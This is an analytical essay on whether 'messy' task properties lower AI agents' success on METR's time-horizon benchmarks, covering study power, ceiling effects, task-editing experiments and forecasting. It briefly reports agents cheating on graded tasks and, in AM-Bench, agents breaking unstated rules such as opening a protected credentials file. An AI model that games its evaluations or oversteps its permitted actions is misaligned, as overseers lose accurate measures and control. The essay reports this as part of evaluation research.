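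Testing factors separately makes an effect harder to find. METR's total had a correlation of 0.5 (the square root of its R²) with excess success. If the 16 factors were independent, equally common and equally harmful, each would have a correlation of only about 0.125. With 162 tasks, a factor needs a correlation of roughly 0.23 to pass the Bonferroni correction for 25 tests. The study would therefore miss each factor about nine times in ten, even if METR's result held. One or two of 16 such factors would pass by luck, which is close to what the study found.

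Overlap between factors weakens this defence. If every pair of METR's factors had a correlation of 0.2, each factor alone would have a correlation of 0.25 with excess success, and more than half of them should pass. But tasks from the same family resemble one another, which makes passing less likely. The null result is therefore evidence against a few strong factors, but only weak evidence against many weak ones that add up. Summing GPT-5.4's marks, with the signs aligned, would have been a fairer comparison.

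### An AI model as rater

An AI model can rate every task in the same way, open every file and repeat the whole job cheaply. The author spot-checked some marks and found them reasonable, but the study doesn't report a measure of agreement with human raters, such as kappa. It would be easy to run GPT-5.4 several times on each task to see how often its marks change, but this would measure only the model's consistency.

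GPT-5.4 also resembles the agents whose results the marks are meant to explain. If a task is routine for it, it may rate the task as needing only known approaches, so the mark would partly reflect how easy the task is for a model. This bias would create a link between marks and success, which makes it more surprising that there is hardly any. Random errors in the marks weaken any link. If only half of the variation in the marks reflected real differences between tasks, every correlation would shrink by about 30%.

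Some factors depend on things the rater can't know. It has no list of the tasks that companies trained other models on, so it has to guess whether a task is "close to training data". Whether an agent can check its own work also depends on the agent. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* argues that a task may look impossible to verify as much because of what current models can do as because of the task itself. GPT-5.4 might rate a task as easy to check because GPT-5.4 could write suitable tests, even though an agent from 2024 could not.

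METR's newer results also give some reason to doubt that models are good judges. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people when METR had them score philosophical arguments. Checking whether a task comes with a scoring script is much simpler than scoring an argument, but judging how much original thinking a task needs is not.

### The ceiling effect

The test is also less informative when an agent succeeds on almost all the tasks. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that Opus 4.6 succeeds on 94% of METR's tasks that take people between 16 minutes and 1.1 hours. If half of those tasks had a harmful property, the property could make a difference of at most 12 percentage points, because the agent would still succeed on 88% of the tasks with the property even if it never failed any of the others. For an agent that succeeds on half of the tasks, the difference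 could be as large as 100 points.

Even a large advantage is hard to see on tasks that the agent usually completes anyway. METR's figures for Opus 4.6 imply a slope of about 0.6 in its formula. If a property made the agent's 12-hour horizon 20 times longer, which is Greenblatt's factor, the agent's predicted success would rise from 50% to 86% on a 12-hour task, but only from 87% to 98% on a half-hour task.

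The author also tried dividing each gap by the spread that chance would produce at that success rate, so that a 10-point shortfall counts about twice as much at 94% as at 50%. The results hardly changed, so the null result does not depend on the choice of scale. However, rescaling cannot add information missing from the runs. For example, if an agent's true success rate is 94% on one task and 99% on another, it will succeed in all eight runs on both tasks more than half the time.

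The ceiling effect is weaker for the other agents. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the time horizon of Opus 4.5 at about five hours, so it should fail more often. Averaging over four agents therefore reduces the problem but does not remove it.

The longest tasks leave plenty of room for failure, but their human times are the least reliable because most are staff estimates. A fourfold error in one of these estimates changes Opus 4.6's predicted success on a task near its time horizon by about 20 percentage points. METR also thinks most of the longest tasks are probably shorter than recorded, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Tasks with overstated times will look easy for agents whatever their other properties.

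The study therefore had little room to find an effect on short tasks, and its results on long tasks were noisy. Cotra makes a similar point about time horizons, calling METR's benchmark nearly saturated and giving a 95% range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

There was still variation in success to explain. *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories* argues that tasks of the same length differ so much in difficulty that METR's estimate of the task length at which agents succeed 80% of the time is roughly ten times too high. Nguyen and Fithian's finding that most sets of repeated runs are all successes or all failures also suggests large differences in difficulty. But those results cover many models, and the weaker ones still fail many of the tasks that are easy for Opus 4.6.

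### Cheating, narrow tasks and crude factors

METR gives a run a score of zero if the agent cheats, and the author points out that agents sometimes cheat on tasks they could have solved honestly. This could hide the benefit of easy checking. Suppose agents can solve 80% of runs on tasks with an open scoring script and 70% on otherwise similar tasks without one. If having the script leads them to cheat in one run in eight, their recorded success rate with the script also falls to 70%. The study does not report the number of cheating runs by factor, so this is only a possibility. Recalculating the gaps without the cheating runs would test it.

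The author's leading explanation is that the spike is more noticeable outside METR's collection. All of METR's tasks are software tasks that a program can score, so the collection leaves out most of the work Greenblatt thinks agents do badly. Greenblatt also thinks the METR tasks that agents still fail are mostly not typical software engineering. A study that compares only fairly tidy tasks could easily miss a difference between tidy and untidy work, just as a study of professional basketball players might find that height hardly matters.

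*OSWorld 2.0 (2026)*, a test of agents that operate a computer through its screen, reports that 76% of the tasks people find hard were also hard for agents, but so were 44% of the tasks people find easy. People can easily close a moving pop-up or check an edited image, while an agent that sees only occasional screenshots can do neither reliably. These difficulties are partly about vision, so they do not confirm Greenblatt's hypothesis, but they do show that some properties of tasks make far more difference than anything the LessWrong study found.

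The factors may also be too crude. *9 kinds of hard to verify tasks* compares dividing tasks into easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify to dividing birds into ravens and everything else. A yes-or-no mark gives the same rating to a task whose answer takes a week of computing to check and one whose answer depends on taste. One reader of that post expects AI to take over tasks that need a lot of computing to check much sooner. If agents already perform differently on the two kinds, averaging them together will hide the difference.

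After reading many transcripts, the author's best guess is that agents do well on tasks that are close to their training data or that they can solve by gradual improvement, and badly on tasks that need a new approach. The one barely significant factor fits this guess, but the study's results are not strong enough to establish it.

### The comparison that would decide

The two studies changed the raters, the factors, the way of combining them and the agents all at once. Two further analyses would separate these changes, and METR has most of the data for both:

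| | Agents up to 2025 | Agents from 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 16 factors, added up | Clear link with success | No published result |
| GPT-5.4's factors | No published result | Little or no link |

If METR's old ratings still predicted which tasks the newer agents fail, the null result would come from GPT-5.4's ratings, the choice of factors, or testing them one by one. If GPT-5.4's ratings predicted the failures of older agents but not newer ones, the cause would be the agents. If both analyses found a link, the 2026 result would probably be due to chance or too little data.

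If the link between messiness and success vanishes for newer agents, they may have learned to cope with messiness, or they may have become so good at METR's tasks that no property of a task can show its effect. Nguyen and Fithian's statistical model could help to separate these explanations. It estimates a difficulty for each task from the results of all 26 AI models together, instead of comparing one agent's success rate with its curve. A task that the strongest agents always complete can still count as unusually hard for its length if weaker ones fail it. Researchers could compare the messiness factors with these difficulties, then check whether the same factors matter for the newest agents on tasks near their own horizons. The second check needs more long tasks.

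Nobody appears to have published a rerun of METR's own messiness ratings on 2026 models. METR's November 2026 measurements include longer and more open-ended tasks, which give strong agents more room to fail. Rating those tasks would be the best opportunity yet to repeat the test, but reliable human times would be hard to get. Newsroom America says METR estimates that the added tasks would take people far longer than the original set, and a commenter replying on *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* reports that the incomplete human timings for HCAST and RE-Bench alone took several researcher-years.

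## Changing one factor at a time in an experiment

The 2025 and 2026 studies both compared different tasks, and tasks that differ in messiness also differ in subject, length and much else. The 2025 correlation therefore can't show that any factor makes agents fail. For example, if most tasks without a way to check the answer were mathematical puzzles, and agents were bad at such puzzles, the missing check would look like a cause of failure even if it did no harm.

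Researchers can test whether a messiness factor affects an agent's success by writing two versions of a task that differ only in that factor, running the same agent many times on each, and comparing the success rates. The subject and required skills stay the same, so they cannot explain a difference.

The edit has to change only the factor being studied, which is difficult. The comparison also needs more runs than METR's usual eight. If an agent's true success rate is about 50%, the standard error of the difference is 25 percentage points with eight runs of each version and 7 points with a hundred. Editing one task shows the effect on that task only, so researchers need to make the same kind of edit to many tasks to generalise.

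Researchers can't change some factors on METR's list one at a time. They can add a query limit or remove a test, but they can't make an invented puzzle come from real life without replacing the task.

### METR's scrambled file names

Kwa and colleagues tried one such edit. In the original HCAST task, the agent has to find a fact in one of many LaTeX and PDF files stored in nested folders. One question asks how many tasks the best-performing agent completed "according to the AR report". METR replaced the folder names with random numbers and gave the files meaningless names such as "final" or "my_file". It also made the instructions vaguer, telling the agent only to look in the resources folder, without naming the report.

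The new version took people more than twice as long, but o1 did better on it:

| Version | o1's success | Human task length | Predicted success | Excess success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 34% | 24 minutes | 60% | −26 points |
| Scrambled names, vaguer instructions | 50% | 53 minutes | 43% | +7 points |

The first two columns of figures are METR's. The predicted rates come from its formula, using o1's 39-minute time horizon and the average slope.

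The agent did better because the original instructions contained a misleading clue. o1 often searched the files for the exact words "AR report", but the document is called the "ARA report", so the search found nothing and o1 guessed. Without the clue, it searched more broadly and found the document more often. People probably lost time because they use file names to decide what to open first, whereas an agent can search the text of many files with one command.

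The gain is uncertain. METR made about a hundred runs across the two versions. If it ran each version 50 times, the 95% range for the change is from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 35. METR also tried several edits and described the most notable one, a choice that favours surprising results. The experiment is better evidence that the edit did not seriously hurt o1's performance than that it helped.

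METR also changed the names and the instructions together. Its account of o1's searches suggests that the instructions caused the difference, but to confirm this, METR would have to run two more versions, one with only the names scrambled and one with only the instructions changed.

A rater might give both versions the same messiness score, because the agent has to look for information in both and none of the 16 factors covers unhelpful file names.

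The most important complication is that the edited version takes humans longer. o1's success rose by 16 points, but its excess success rose by 33 because predicted success fell as the task got longer. Even if o1's success had stayed at 34%, its excess success would have risen by 17 points, making the edit seem to help o1.

Someone deciding whether to tidy a folder before handing it to an agent needs the change in success. Someone predicting success from task length needs the change in excess success, which requires researchers to pay people to do both the original and edited versions. Some edits make it impossible to measure how long people take, because METR times only successful attempts and hardly anyone can succeed when the instructions leave out something essential that they can't find or guess. The experiments below therefore show how an edit affects agents, but not whether it hurts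 them more than it would hurt people.

### Removing information from the instructions

*LHAW*, which Scale AI published in February 2026, starts from tasks with complete instructions and removes pieces of them. It sorts the missing information into four types:

| Type | What the agent does not know | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | What to produce, or what counts as finished | "Write the summary", but of what, and how long? |
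| Constraint | The rules, limits or methods to follow | "List top customers", but by revenue or by number of orders? |
| Input | Which data, file or system to use | "Use the latest dataset", but where is it? |
| Context | Background that the request takes for granted | "Send the report to the team", but which team? |

A language model reads the full instructions, picks out removable segments, and gives each one two scores of 0, 0.5 or 1. The first score is for how badly the task would go if the agent used a wrong value, and the second is for how easily the agent could guess the right one. A segment's priority is the first score times one minus the second. The name of a required output file gets the top priority, 1, because a wrong name fails the task and the agent could not guess the right one. The name of an input file gets a priority of 0.5, because the agent might find the file by listing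 the folder. The model then deletes one or two segments and repairs the grammar.

The researchers then had agents attempt each edited task several times to see whether the gap mattered. A gap is outcome-critical if every attempt fails, divergent if the results vary, and benign if the agent still reliably succeeds. They also discarded edits that created a different but complete task. For example, if "find all users between 18 and 34" loses its age range, an agent that lists every user has done what the new instructions ask, so marking it wrong against the original answer would not measure the effect of vagueness.

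The final collection has 285 edited tasks from three existing benchmarks. The figures below are the share of tasks that an agent solved at least once in three attempts, averaged over four or five models. In the last column, agents could ask questions of a simulated user who knew the missing information.

| Source of the tasks | Full instructions | Information removed | Removed, but the agent can ask |
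|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas (using online tools) | 96% | 44% | 73% |
| TheAgentCompany (office work) | 66% | 30% | 37% |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repair) | 91% | 73% | 79% |

The last column shows that agents regained some of the lost success when they could get the missing information, which strengthens the case that its absence caused the failures.

The size of the drops means less because it depends on the mix of gaps, which the researchers chose. Half of the MCP-Atlas tasks have outcome-critical gaps, 30% have divergent ones and 20% have benign ones. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 14%, 73% and 90% of the tasks in these groups, or 47% overall. If 20% of the gaps had been outcome-critical and 50% benign, the same success rates would give 70%. The baseline is also a little too high because the researchers kept only MCP-Atlas tasks that three particular models had each solved at least once. This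 selection guarantees those three a perfect score with full instructions, while the two other models scored 87% and 93%.

The effect of each type of missing information depends on the setting. On MCP-Atlas, Opus 4.5 solved 37% of the tasks with a missing constraint and 41% of those with a missing input. It solved 92% of those with missing context, but there were only about a dozen of them. On SWE-Bench Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 91% of the tasks with a missing input and 64% of those with a missing goal. This is probably because a coding agent can find a missing file name by searching the code, but can't learn from the code what the user wanted.

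*LHAW* also tried replacing information with vague words instead of deleting it. Gemini 3 Flash solved 30% of the office tasks after deletion and 19% after vague wording. *LHAW*'s explanation is that phrases such as "the file" lead agents to make confident wrong assumptions, while an obvious gap may prompt them to notice that something is missing. Similarly, the poor clue about the "AR report" hurt o1 more than having no clue.

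### Finishing the work and keeping to the rules

*AM-Bench*, from October 2026, measures completion and compliance separately and requires both for success. Completion means that the agent produced the required result and took the required steps. Compliance means that it followed every rule of the original task, including rules that the edited instructions no longer mention.

In one task, the agent has to set a folder's access permissions. It completes the task if it applies the prescribed settings and checks them. If it also opens a protected credentials file, it fails on compliance, and the run does not count as a success even though the permissions are right.

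The study uses 48 tasks with full instructions and six edited versions of each. Each edited version makes either the goal, the context or the constraints ambiguous or missing. The study's "context" includes what *LHAW* calls inputs. Five models, each in four scaffolds, attempted all seven versions of each task three times, for a total of 20,160 runs.

| Instructions | Completion | Compliance | Success |
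|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

Averaged over the ambiguous and missing versions, unclear goals cut completion by 57 points. Unclear constraints cut completion by only 2 points but compliance by 73. Success falls by almost the same amount with either factor, 58 points in one case and 60 in the other.

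A messiness score would also hide this difference, because it would add one point whether the task lacks a clear goal or clear constraints. The difference is large for the person who assigned the task. An agent without a clear goal usually leaves the work unfinished, which is easy to see, but one without clear constraints hands in work that looks finished and may have broken a rule to produce it. Separate totals for factors that stop agents finishing and factors that lead them to break rules would show the difference.

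The effect of a missing rule also depends on how researchers score the task. If a program checks only the finished work, removing the constraints barely changes completion, which goes from 77.0% to 77.5%. If the program also checks whether the agent followed the rules, success falls from 76.5% to zero. In a study like METR's, the same kind of missing rule could therefore seem to have no effect or to cause complete failure, depending on what each task's scoring program checks.

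The researchers gave agents tools that break the original rules, and agents who had never seen those rules used the tools. Many people would have done the same, so the zero is not a sign that agents are reckless.

Some runs went unfinished because the agent sensibly stopped to ask a question and nobody answered. To estimate how much answers would have helped, *AM-Bench* scored every run that included a question at the same agent's average result under full instructions. Success with a missing goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but success with missing constraints rose only to 3.2%, because agents seldom ask about a rule when nothing suggests that it exists.

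How much a gap in the instructions lowers success also depends on the agent. Of the five models in the study, the two GPT-5.6 models had the highest success with full instructions and the lowest, on average, with edited ones. Changing the scaffold from OpenClaw to NullClaw raised one model's average success on the edited tasks by 8.6 points and lowered another's by 8.1. A fixed number of points per factor therefore couldn't be right for all of these agents.

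### A changing environment

*Gaia2* tests in isolation one way a changing environment hurts agents. In its timed tasks, events happen on a simulated clock. For example, the agent has to message several colleagues to ask who is ordering a cab, and order one itself if nobody replies within three minutes. The clock normally keeps running while the model generates its response, but the researchers also ran the same tasks without counting that time.

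Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate rose from 8.1% to 26.7%, and that of GPT-5 with its longest reasoning setting rose from 0% to 34.4%. At that setting, GPT-5 could therefore work out what to do in about a third of the tasks, but never in time. With the clock running, more reasoning lowered GPT-5's success rate on the timed tasks, from 5.2% with minimal reasoning to 2.3% with low and 0% with high. On ordinary tasks that require a long series of actions, more reasoning raised its success rate, from 32% to 53% and 69%.

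The comparison isolates the effect of being slow, not the full effect of a changing environment, because events still happen when thinking time isn't counted. Newer models still have trouble with timed tasks. *DynaWeave* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 4.4% on the timed tasks and 79.4% on the ordinary ones.

They also ran models on ToolMaze, a benchmark that makes an agent's tools fail during a task. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 70% of the tasks with no faults, and its success under each kind of fault was:

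| What goes wrong with a tool | Success | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| It reports an error for a while, then works again | 67% | 3 points |
| It reports an error and never works again | 27% | 43 points |
| It gives wrong results for a while, without an error | 17% | 53 points |
| It gives wrong results from then on, without an error | 14% | 56 points |

The worst fault lowers scores about 20 times as much as the mildest, yet all four would get the same mark for a dynamic environment. Models also differ in how well they cope with temporary errors. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost only 2 or 3 points, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 12 and GLM-5.1 lost 16, no better than the much older GPT-4o, which lost 12. All five models lost more than 45 points when they were given wrong results without an error message.

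Yang and colleagues also describe a way to add changes to existing tasks so that the original and changed versions can still be compared. In one example, another customer books a hotel room just after the agent has found that it is free. The team checks that the new scoring program gives the same results as the old one when the change is switched off, that it rejects a solution that ignores the change, and that it accepts one that adapts to it. They used the resulting tasks to train small models, but researchers could also use each pair of original and changed tasks to measure how much the change lowers an agent's performance.

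### Irreversible actions and limited attempts

Nobody appears to have published a similar experiment on irreversible mistakes, in which language-model agents attempt two versions of a task that differ only in whether the agents can undo their mistakes.

*REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) tests programs that learn to steer simulated objects, and its design is the right one for isolating a single factor. One task contains a drain that pulls the object in with more force than the program can apply, so falling in is permanent. In the matching task, the drain has the same shape and position but pulls with only 80% of the program's maximum force, so the object can escape. The route is equally awkward in both, so any extra failures in the first must come from irreversibility. For an office agent, an equivalent pair could be the same filing job with and without a recycle bin.

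The closest test on language models is *UndoBench* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), which studies actions that do harm if the agent repeats them. It gave two small open models 12 kinds of office and technical work, such as renewing a subscription or transferring money, and ran each task in pairs with the same random seed. In one run of each pair, a service carried out the agent's request but its confirmation got lost, so the agent saw an error and could not tell whether the action had gone through. Success fell from 83.5% without the fault to 39.0% with it, often because the agent sent the request again and the customer paid twice.

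That comparison varies the fault. A second comparison in the study comes closer to varying whether the damage can be undone. Some of the services could recognise a repeated request by a key attached to it and ignore the repeat. Among pairs in which the agent succeeded without the fault, keys raised the success rate with the fault from 40% to 100% on the subscription task and from 65% to 100% on the money transfer. In each case the task, the models and the fault were the same with and without keys, so the gain came from making repeats harmless.

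It shows little about the models' judgement, though, because the software around them was set to resend failed requests up to three times. Most of the services also ignored the keys. Success across all 12 kinds of work rose only from 43% to 53%, with a 95% range for the gain of 0 to 24 points.

In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) changed the agent instead of the task, letting it restore its files and working memory to an earlier point whenever it got stuck. Without this option, GPT-5.4 succeeded on 62.2% of 82 engineering tasks. Rewinding gave the best final results for both GPT-5.4 and its smaller version. The agent also kept a summary of what had gone wrong, so the comparison changes two things at once. But rewinding also beat restarting from the beginning with notes on earlier attempts, so the notes alone do not explain the gain.

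*The Retry Tax* (2026) uses recorded runs to estimate how the number of attempts allowed affects completion. It puts several runs of the same agent on the same tasks in different orders and counts how many tasks the agent would have completed if allowed one attempt, two attempts and so on. Each attempt starts from scratch, with no feedback from the one before. For one version of the coding agent OpenHands, completion was 59.7% with one attempt and 70.0% with four.

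If every task had the same 59.7% chance of success on each attempt, the agent would complete 97% of them within four attempts. The actual gain is much smaller, which means that most failures come from tasks the agent can hardly ever do, where a limit on attempts makes little difference. Replaying old runs also leaves out changes in behaviour. An agent that knows it has a single attempt might check its work more carefully, and one that gets feedback between attempts might learn from its mistakes. METR's factor for limited resources concerns limits within a run, where the agent gets feedback. Researchers could test the effect of those limits directly by running the same hidden-function puzzle with ten queries and with a thousand.

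## Using a messiness score to estimate success on a new task

Editing a task shows what one factor does, but it takes dozens of runs per version, so someone with a single new task needs a quicker estimate. The obvious method is to estimate how long the task takes people, read the agent's predicted success rate from METR's curve, score the task on the 16 factors, and correct the prediction by the published slope of about 8 percentage points per factor. The calculations below illustrate this method. They are not METR's, and all the slope's weaknesses apply to them.

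### A worked correction

In the invented payment task, an agent must find out why a shop sometimes charges customers twice. If the task takes a baseliner four hours, an agent with a 60-minute time horizon and the average slope has a predicted success rate of 23%. The curve already reflects tasks of average messiness, which is 3.2, so only points above that count. Raters could reasonably give this task anything from 4 to 10. Subtracting 8.1 percentage points for each extra point lowers the prediction to 17% at a score of 4 and to −32% at a score of 10.

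Working in log-odds, the logarithm of the odds of success, avoids impossible answers like this. Near a 50% success rate, a change of 1 in the log-odds moves the success rate by about 25 percentage points, so a change of 8.1 points corresponds to about 0.32. Adding this penalty to METR's curve, with $m$ for the messiness score, gives the corrected prediction:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = 0.87\,(\ln h - \ln t) - 0.32\,(m - 3.2)$$

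For the payment task, this gives a 19% chance of success at a score of 4 and a 3% chance at a score of 10. Both estimates are possible, and the sixfold difference comes from marks on which careful raters could disagree.

The table shows the results of both methods for a task exactly as long as the agent's horizon, where the agent has a 50% chance of success on an average task. The last column shows what the agent's horizon would be if every task had that messiness score.

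| Messiness score | Straight line | Log-odds | Equivalent horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76% | 74% | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| 3.2 | 50% | 50% | 60 minutes |
| 5 | 35% | 36% | 31 minutes |
| 8 | 11% | 17% | 10 minutes |
| 12 | −21% | 5% | 2 minutes |

Each extra point of messiness effectively divides the agent's time horizon, at any success rate, by about 1.45 (e^(0.32/0.87)). For example, an agent that succeeds 80% of the time on 12-minute tasks of average messiness would succeed as often on tasks scoring 6 only if they were about four minutes long.

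The two methods give nearly the same estimates for messiness scores from 0 to 5 but diverge above that. The bottom row is beyond the rated range of 0 to 8, where using log-odds keeps the estimate between 0% and 100%, though it may still be wrong.

The factor of 1.45 is also probably too small. The slope is an average over tasks with a wide range of predicted success rates, and rates further from 50% need a larger change in log-odds to move by 8.1 points. If most tasks had predicted rates near 20% or 80%, the factor would be about 1.8 and the estimate for a score of 12 would be 1%. The uncertainty in the slope matters just as much, since a slope of 4 points of success per factor gives an estimate of 20% at a score of 12, and a slope of 12 points gives about 1%.

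Using one slope for every agent has some support. In its March 2026 review of its modelling choices, METR left out one family of tasks at a time and predicted the results on it. A shared slope gave better predictions than a separate slope for each model. The review also lists a change METR had not made, letting a task's difficulty for AI differ from its human length, for example because the task is messy. Until someone fits such a model to recent agents, the correction is based on AI models from 2025 and earlier. The 2026 study of newer agents found hardly any link between its own factors and success.

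### Whose time to use

The first step can change the prediction more than the messiness score does. Kwa and colleagues ran three models on issues from one of METR's own code repositories, including the ones on which outside baseliners took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers. Maintainers graded each submission as they would a colleague's work, from 0 for a solution that needed fundamental changes to 1 for one they could merge (add to the project) unchanged.

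Four of the issues have times from both groups. The table compares o1's average grade on them with the success rates that METR's formula predicts from each group's times. The predictions use o1's 39-minute horizon and the average slope.

| Issue | Maintainer | Baseliner | Predicted from maintainer's time | Predicted from baseliner's time | o1's average grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix a missing-file error | 5 min | 81 min | 86% | 35% | 0.88 |
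| Correct the weighting in a statistical method | 20 min | 113 min | 64% | 28% | 0 |
| Part of a larger issue | 5 min | 69 min | 86% | 38% | 0.85 |
| Write comments in ten files | 5 min | 93 min | 86% | 32% | 0 |
| Average | | | 80% | 33% | 0.43 |

The average grade is much closer to the prediction from the baseliners' times, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that the agents' results were consistent only with those times. The evidence is limited to 24 runs on four issues. A grade is also not quite a success rate, and o1 did either very well or very badly on each issue. One baseliner's work earned only 0.25, so that issue would have taken longer to finish properly.

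Someone who used the maintainers' times would see an agent failing five-minute tasks and might attribute the failures to messiness. By the conversion above, a 5- to 18-fold gap in human task length has the same effect as 4 to 8 extra points of messiness. Most of that apparent messiness would be missing context, which the 16 factors don't include.

Baseliners often did not know the tools, and some had to look up basic statistical methods. The models knew the tools and methods but struggled with the larger context of a real codebase. A baseliner's time still works as a stand-in for how difficult a task is for an agent, even though the two struggle with different things.

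The time estimate should be how long a competent outsider would need. If a manager knows only that an experienced employee takes 20 minutes, METR's gap between experienced employees and outsiders suggests 100 minutes to six hours for an outsider. For the agent with a 60-minute horizon, predicted success then falls from 72% to between 39% and 17%. The manager should not also add messiness points for unfamiliar code, since the longer time already includes that difficulty.

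Witkin instead argues from the same gap that METR's times are inflated. He says a task that METR counts as five hours long might take a suitable expert one hour, so it would be misleading to claim that AI can do five hours of human work. His objection is fair if the reader is comparing the agent with experienced staff. But it does not make baseliners' times worse predictors of what agents can do, and on METR's own issues they were better predictors.

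METR's staff watched 50 recordings of baseliners and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit. A time estimate for a short task that leaves out this overhead will not be comparable with METR's times.

### What counts as success

The prediction also depends on whether success means passing tests or passing human review. In August 2025, METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 real issues from two large open-source projects. The issues had taken the projects' maintainers between 20 minutes and four hours each, and 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests for 38% (± 19 points) of the issues. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and found several faults in each, so none could be merged as it stood.

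With a time horizon of about an hour, the model has a predicted success rate of 44% on a 1.3-hour task. It did about that well on the tests, so by that standard these issues were no harder than METR's usual tasks of that length. The reviewers judged the same code on the same tasks and found that it never succeeded, so the difference came from the standard used to judge success.

A messiness score could capture part of this change. When a person judges the work, a rater would mark the factor for manual scoring and perhaps also the factors for implicit requirements and unstated scoring rules. Those three extra points would lower the predicted success rate from 44% to 23%. With a 23% chance of success, 15 rejections in a row would happen only about 2% of the time, so the correction is too small to account for the strict standard METR applied.

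That standard may be stricter than a particular user needs, since both projects are mature and require thorough documentation and tests. METR also did little to tune the agent. It estimated very roughly that a person would need 26 minutes to fix a submission that had passed the tests, about a third of the time the original work took. For a user willing to make those fixes, the useful estimate is how much time the agent saves, which can be substantial even if none of its submissions are ready to use.

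The March 2026 study in which maintainers reviewed AI-written changes measured the same gap on a larger scale. It covered 95 issues from three projects and five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. After adjusting for how often the maintainers rejected human-written changes that had already been accepted, METR found that the maintainers' acceptance rate was on average 24 percentage points lower than the test pass rate. Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was about 50 minutes based on the tests and 8 minutes based on the maintainers' decisions. GPT-5's was 39 minutes and 2 minutes, respectively.

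By the conversion above, having maintainers instead of tests judge Sonnet 4.5's work has about the same effect as adding five points of messiness, although a rater would add only one point for manual scoring. The time horizons are imprecise because most of the issues are short and METR had only annotators' estimates of how long they take.

People who know the work grade it more consistently. When METR had different people grade submissions to its internal issues, the maintainers' grades correlated at 88% to 91%, and outside contractors' grades at 50% to 60%. The maintainers also took 3.5 minutes per submission, compared with 8 for the contractors.

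The success rate an agent needs depends on how long its results take to check. If a maintainer needs 3.5 minutes to check a submission, and a failed one saves no time, the agent is worth using on a five-minute job only if it succeeds at least 70% of the time, but on a 20-minute job 18% is enough. A messy task with a low predicted success rate can therefore be worth trying if failures waste little time and are easy to spot. A task whose errors are hard to spot may need a success rate far higher than these methods can estimate.

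### Forecasting when agents will manage messier work

For forecasts of when agents will be able to do work of a certain length, the size of the messiness penalty matters less than whether it grows. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1's 39-minute horizon and a past doubling time of 218 days. At that rate, reaching a horizon of one working month (167 hours) takes about eight doublings, or 4.8 years from o1's release. If messy tasks halved the horizon, agents would reach one month 0.6 years later, the time needed for one more doubling. If the horizon on messy tasks took twice as long to double, the delay would be 4.8 years.

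On these figures, each point of messiness divides the horizon by 1.45 and so delays the milestone by about four months. Agents would reach it on tasks with a score of 8 a year and a half later than on average tasks. Progress has been faster than the example assumes. In January 2026, METR noted that time horizons had risen about sixfold in nine months, which implies a doubling every three and a half months and a delay of about two months per point.

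All of this assumes that agents improve equally fast on messy and tidy work. Success rates on the messier and cleaner halves of METR's 2025 tasks rose by similar amounts, which supports the assumption. In the study of maintainers' decisions, however, the acceptance rate rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the rate of passing tests, which is evidence against it. METR calls this evidence weak, and the difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release.

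A constant penalty per point can also slow progress if longer work is messier. Suppose that real projects gain half a point more messiness with every doubling of length than METR's tasks do. An agent's measured horizon would then have to double about 1.27 times for the agent to handle real work twice as long. This would delay the milestone in Kwa and colleagues' example by 1.3 years, and the gap between the measured horizon and the length of real work the agent can handle would keep widening.

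Witkin makes a related objection to the times recorded for humans. Experts might finish METR's long tasks much faster than its baseliners did, while hardly anyone could do the short ones faster. The true range of task lengths may therefore be narrower than the recorded one, which would make progress slower than METR's trend suggests. In its January cautions, METR replies that its tasks span a factor of about 10,000 in length, so even errors that grow with length would hardly change the long-run doubling time. It concedes that having too few measured times for long tasks could distort its estimate of how much progress sped up in 2025.

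### What METR expects and warns against

In a conversation recorded in September 2025, Filan asked Rein whether researchers would still use time horizons in two years. Rein's best guess was that they would, if METR could keep measuring them, but "with different weightings or multiples or something" based on factors such as messiness. Dividing a horizon by 1.45 for each point of messiness is a crude version of such a multiplier. METR warns on its results page that its tasks are much cleaner than real work, but it applies no multiplier to the horizons there.

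METR's January 2026 cautions suggest that a multiplier would be hard to rely on because the horizon it would multiply is uncertain, often by a factor of two in each direction. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% range of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that range is 11 times the bottom, a difference equivalent to more than six points of messiness.

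For some kinds of work, success may not fall as tasks get longer, in which case it makes little sense to predict success from a time horizon and then correct for messiness. METR reports that on SWE-Lancer, OpenAI's collection of paid freelance programming jobs, a job's price did not correlate with a model's success rate. Price should roughly track the hours a job takes, and METR says it does not know why it found no correlation.

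METR also warns that a 50% horizon of some number of hours does not mean every shorter task can be delegated, since some work needs far greater reliability. Doubling the horizon does not halve the human effort either, because an agent that needs help half as often will probably fail in more complicated ways that take longer to fix. METR's agents work alone, so its horizons do not establish how well an agent would do on a long project with a manager's feedback.

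### A checklist for claims based on messiness

The questions below apply to any claim based on messiness ratings. The right-hand column applies them to Witkin's observation that, in METR's chart of the messier half of its tasks, no model succeeded more than 30% of the time.

| Question | Witkin's observation |
|---|---|
| Does the comparison hold human task length fixed? | No. The messier half of the tasks is also the longer half |
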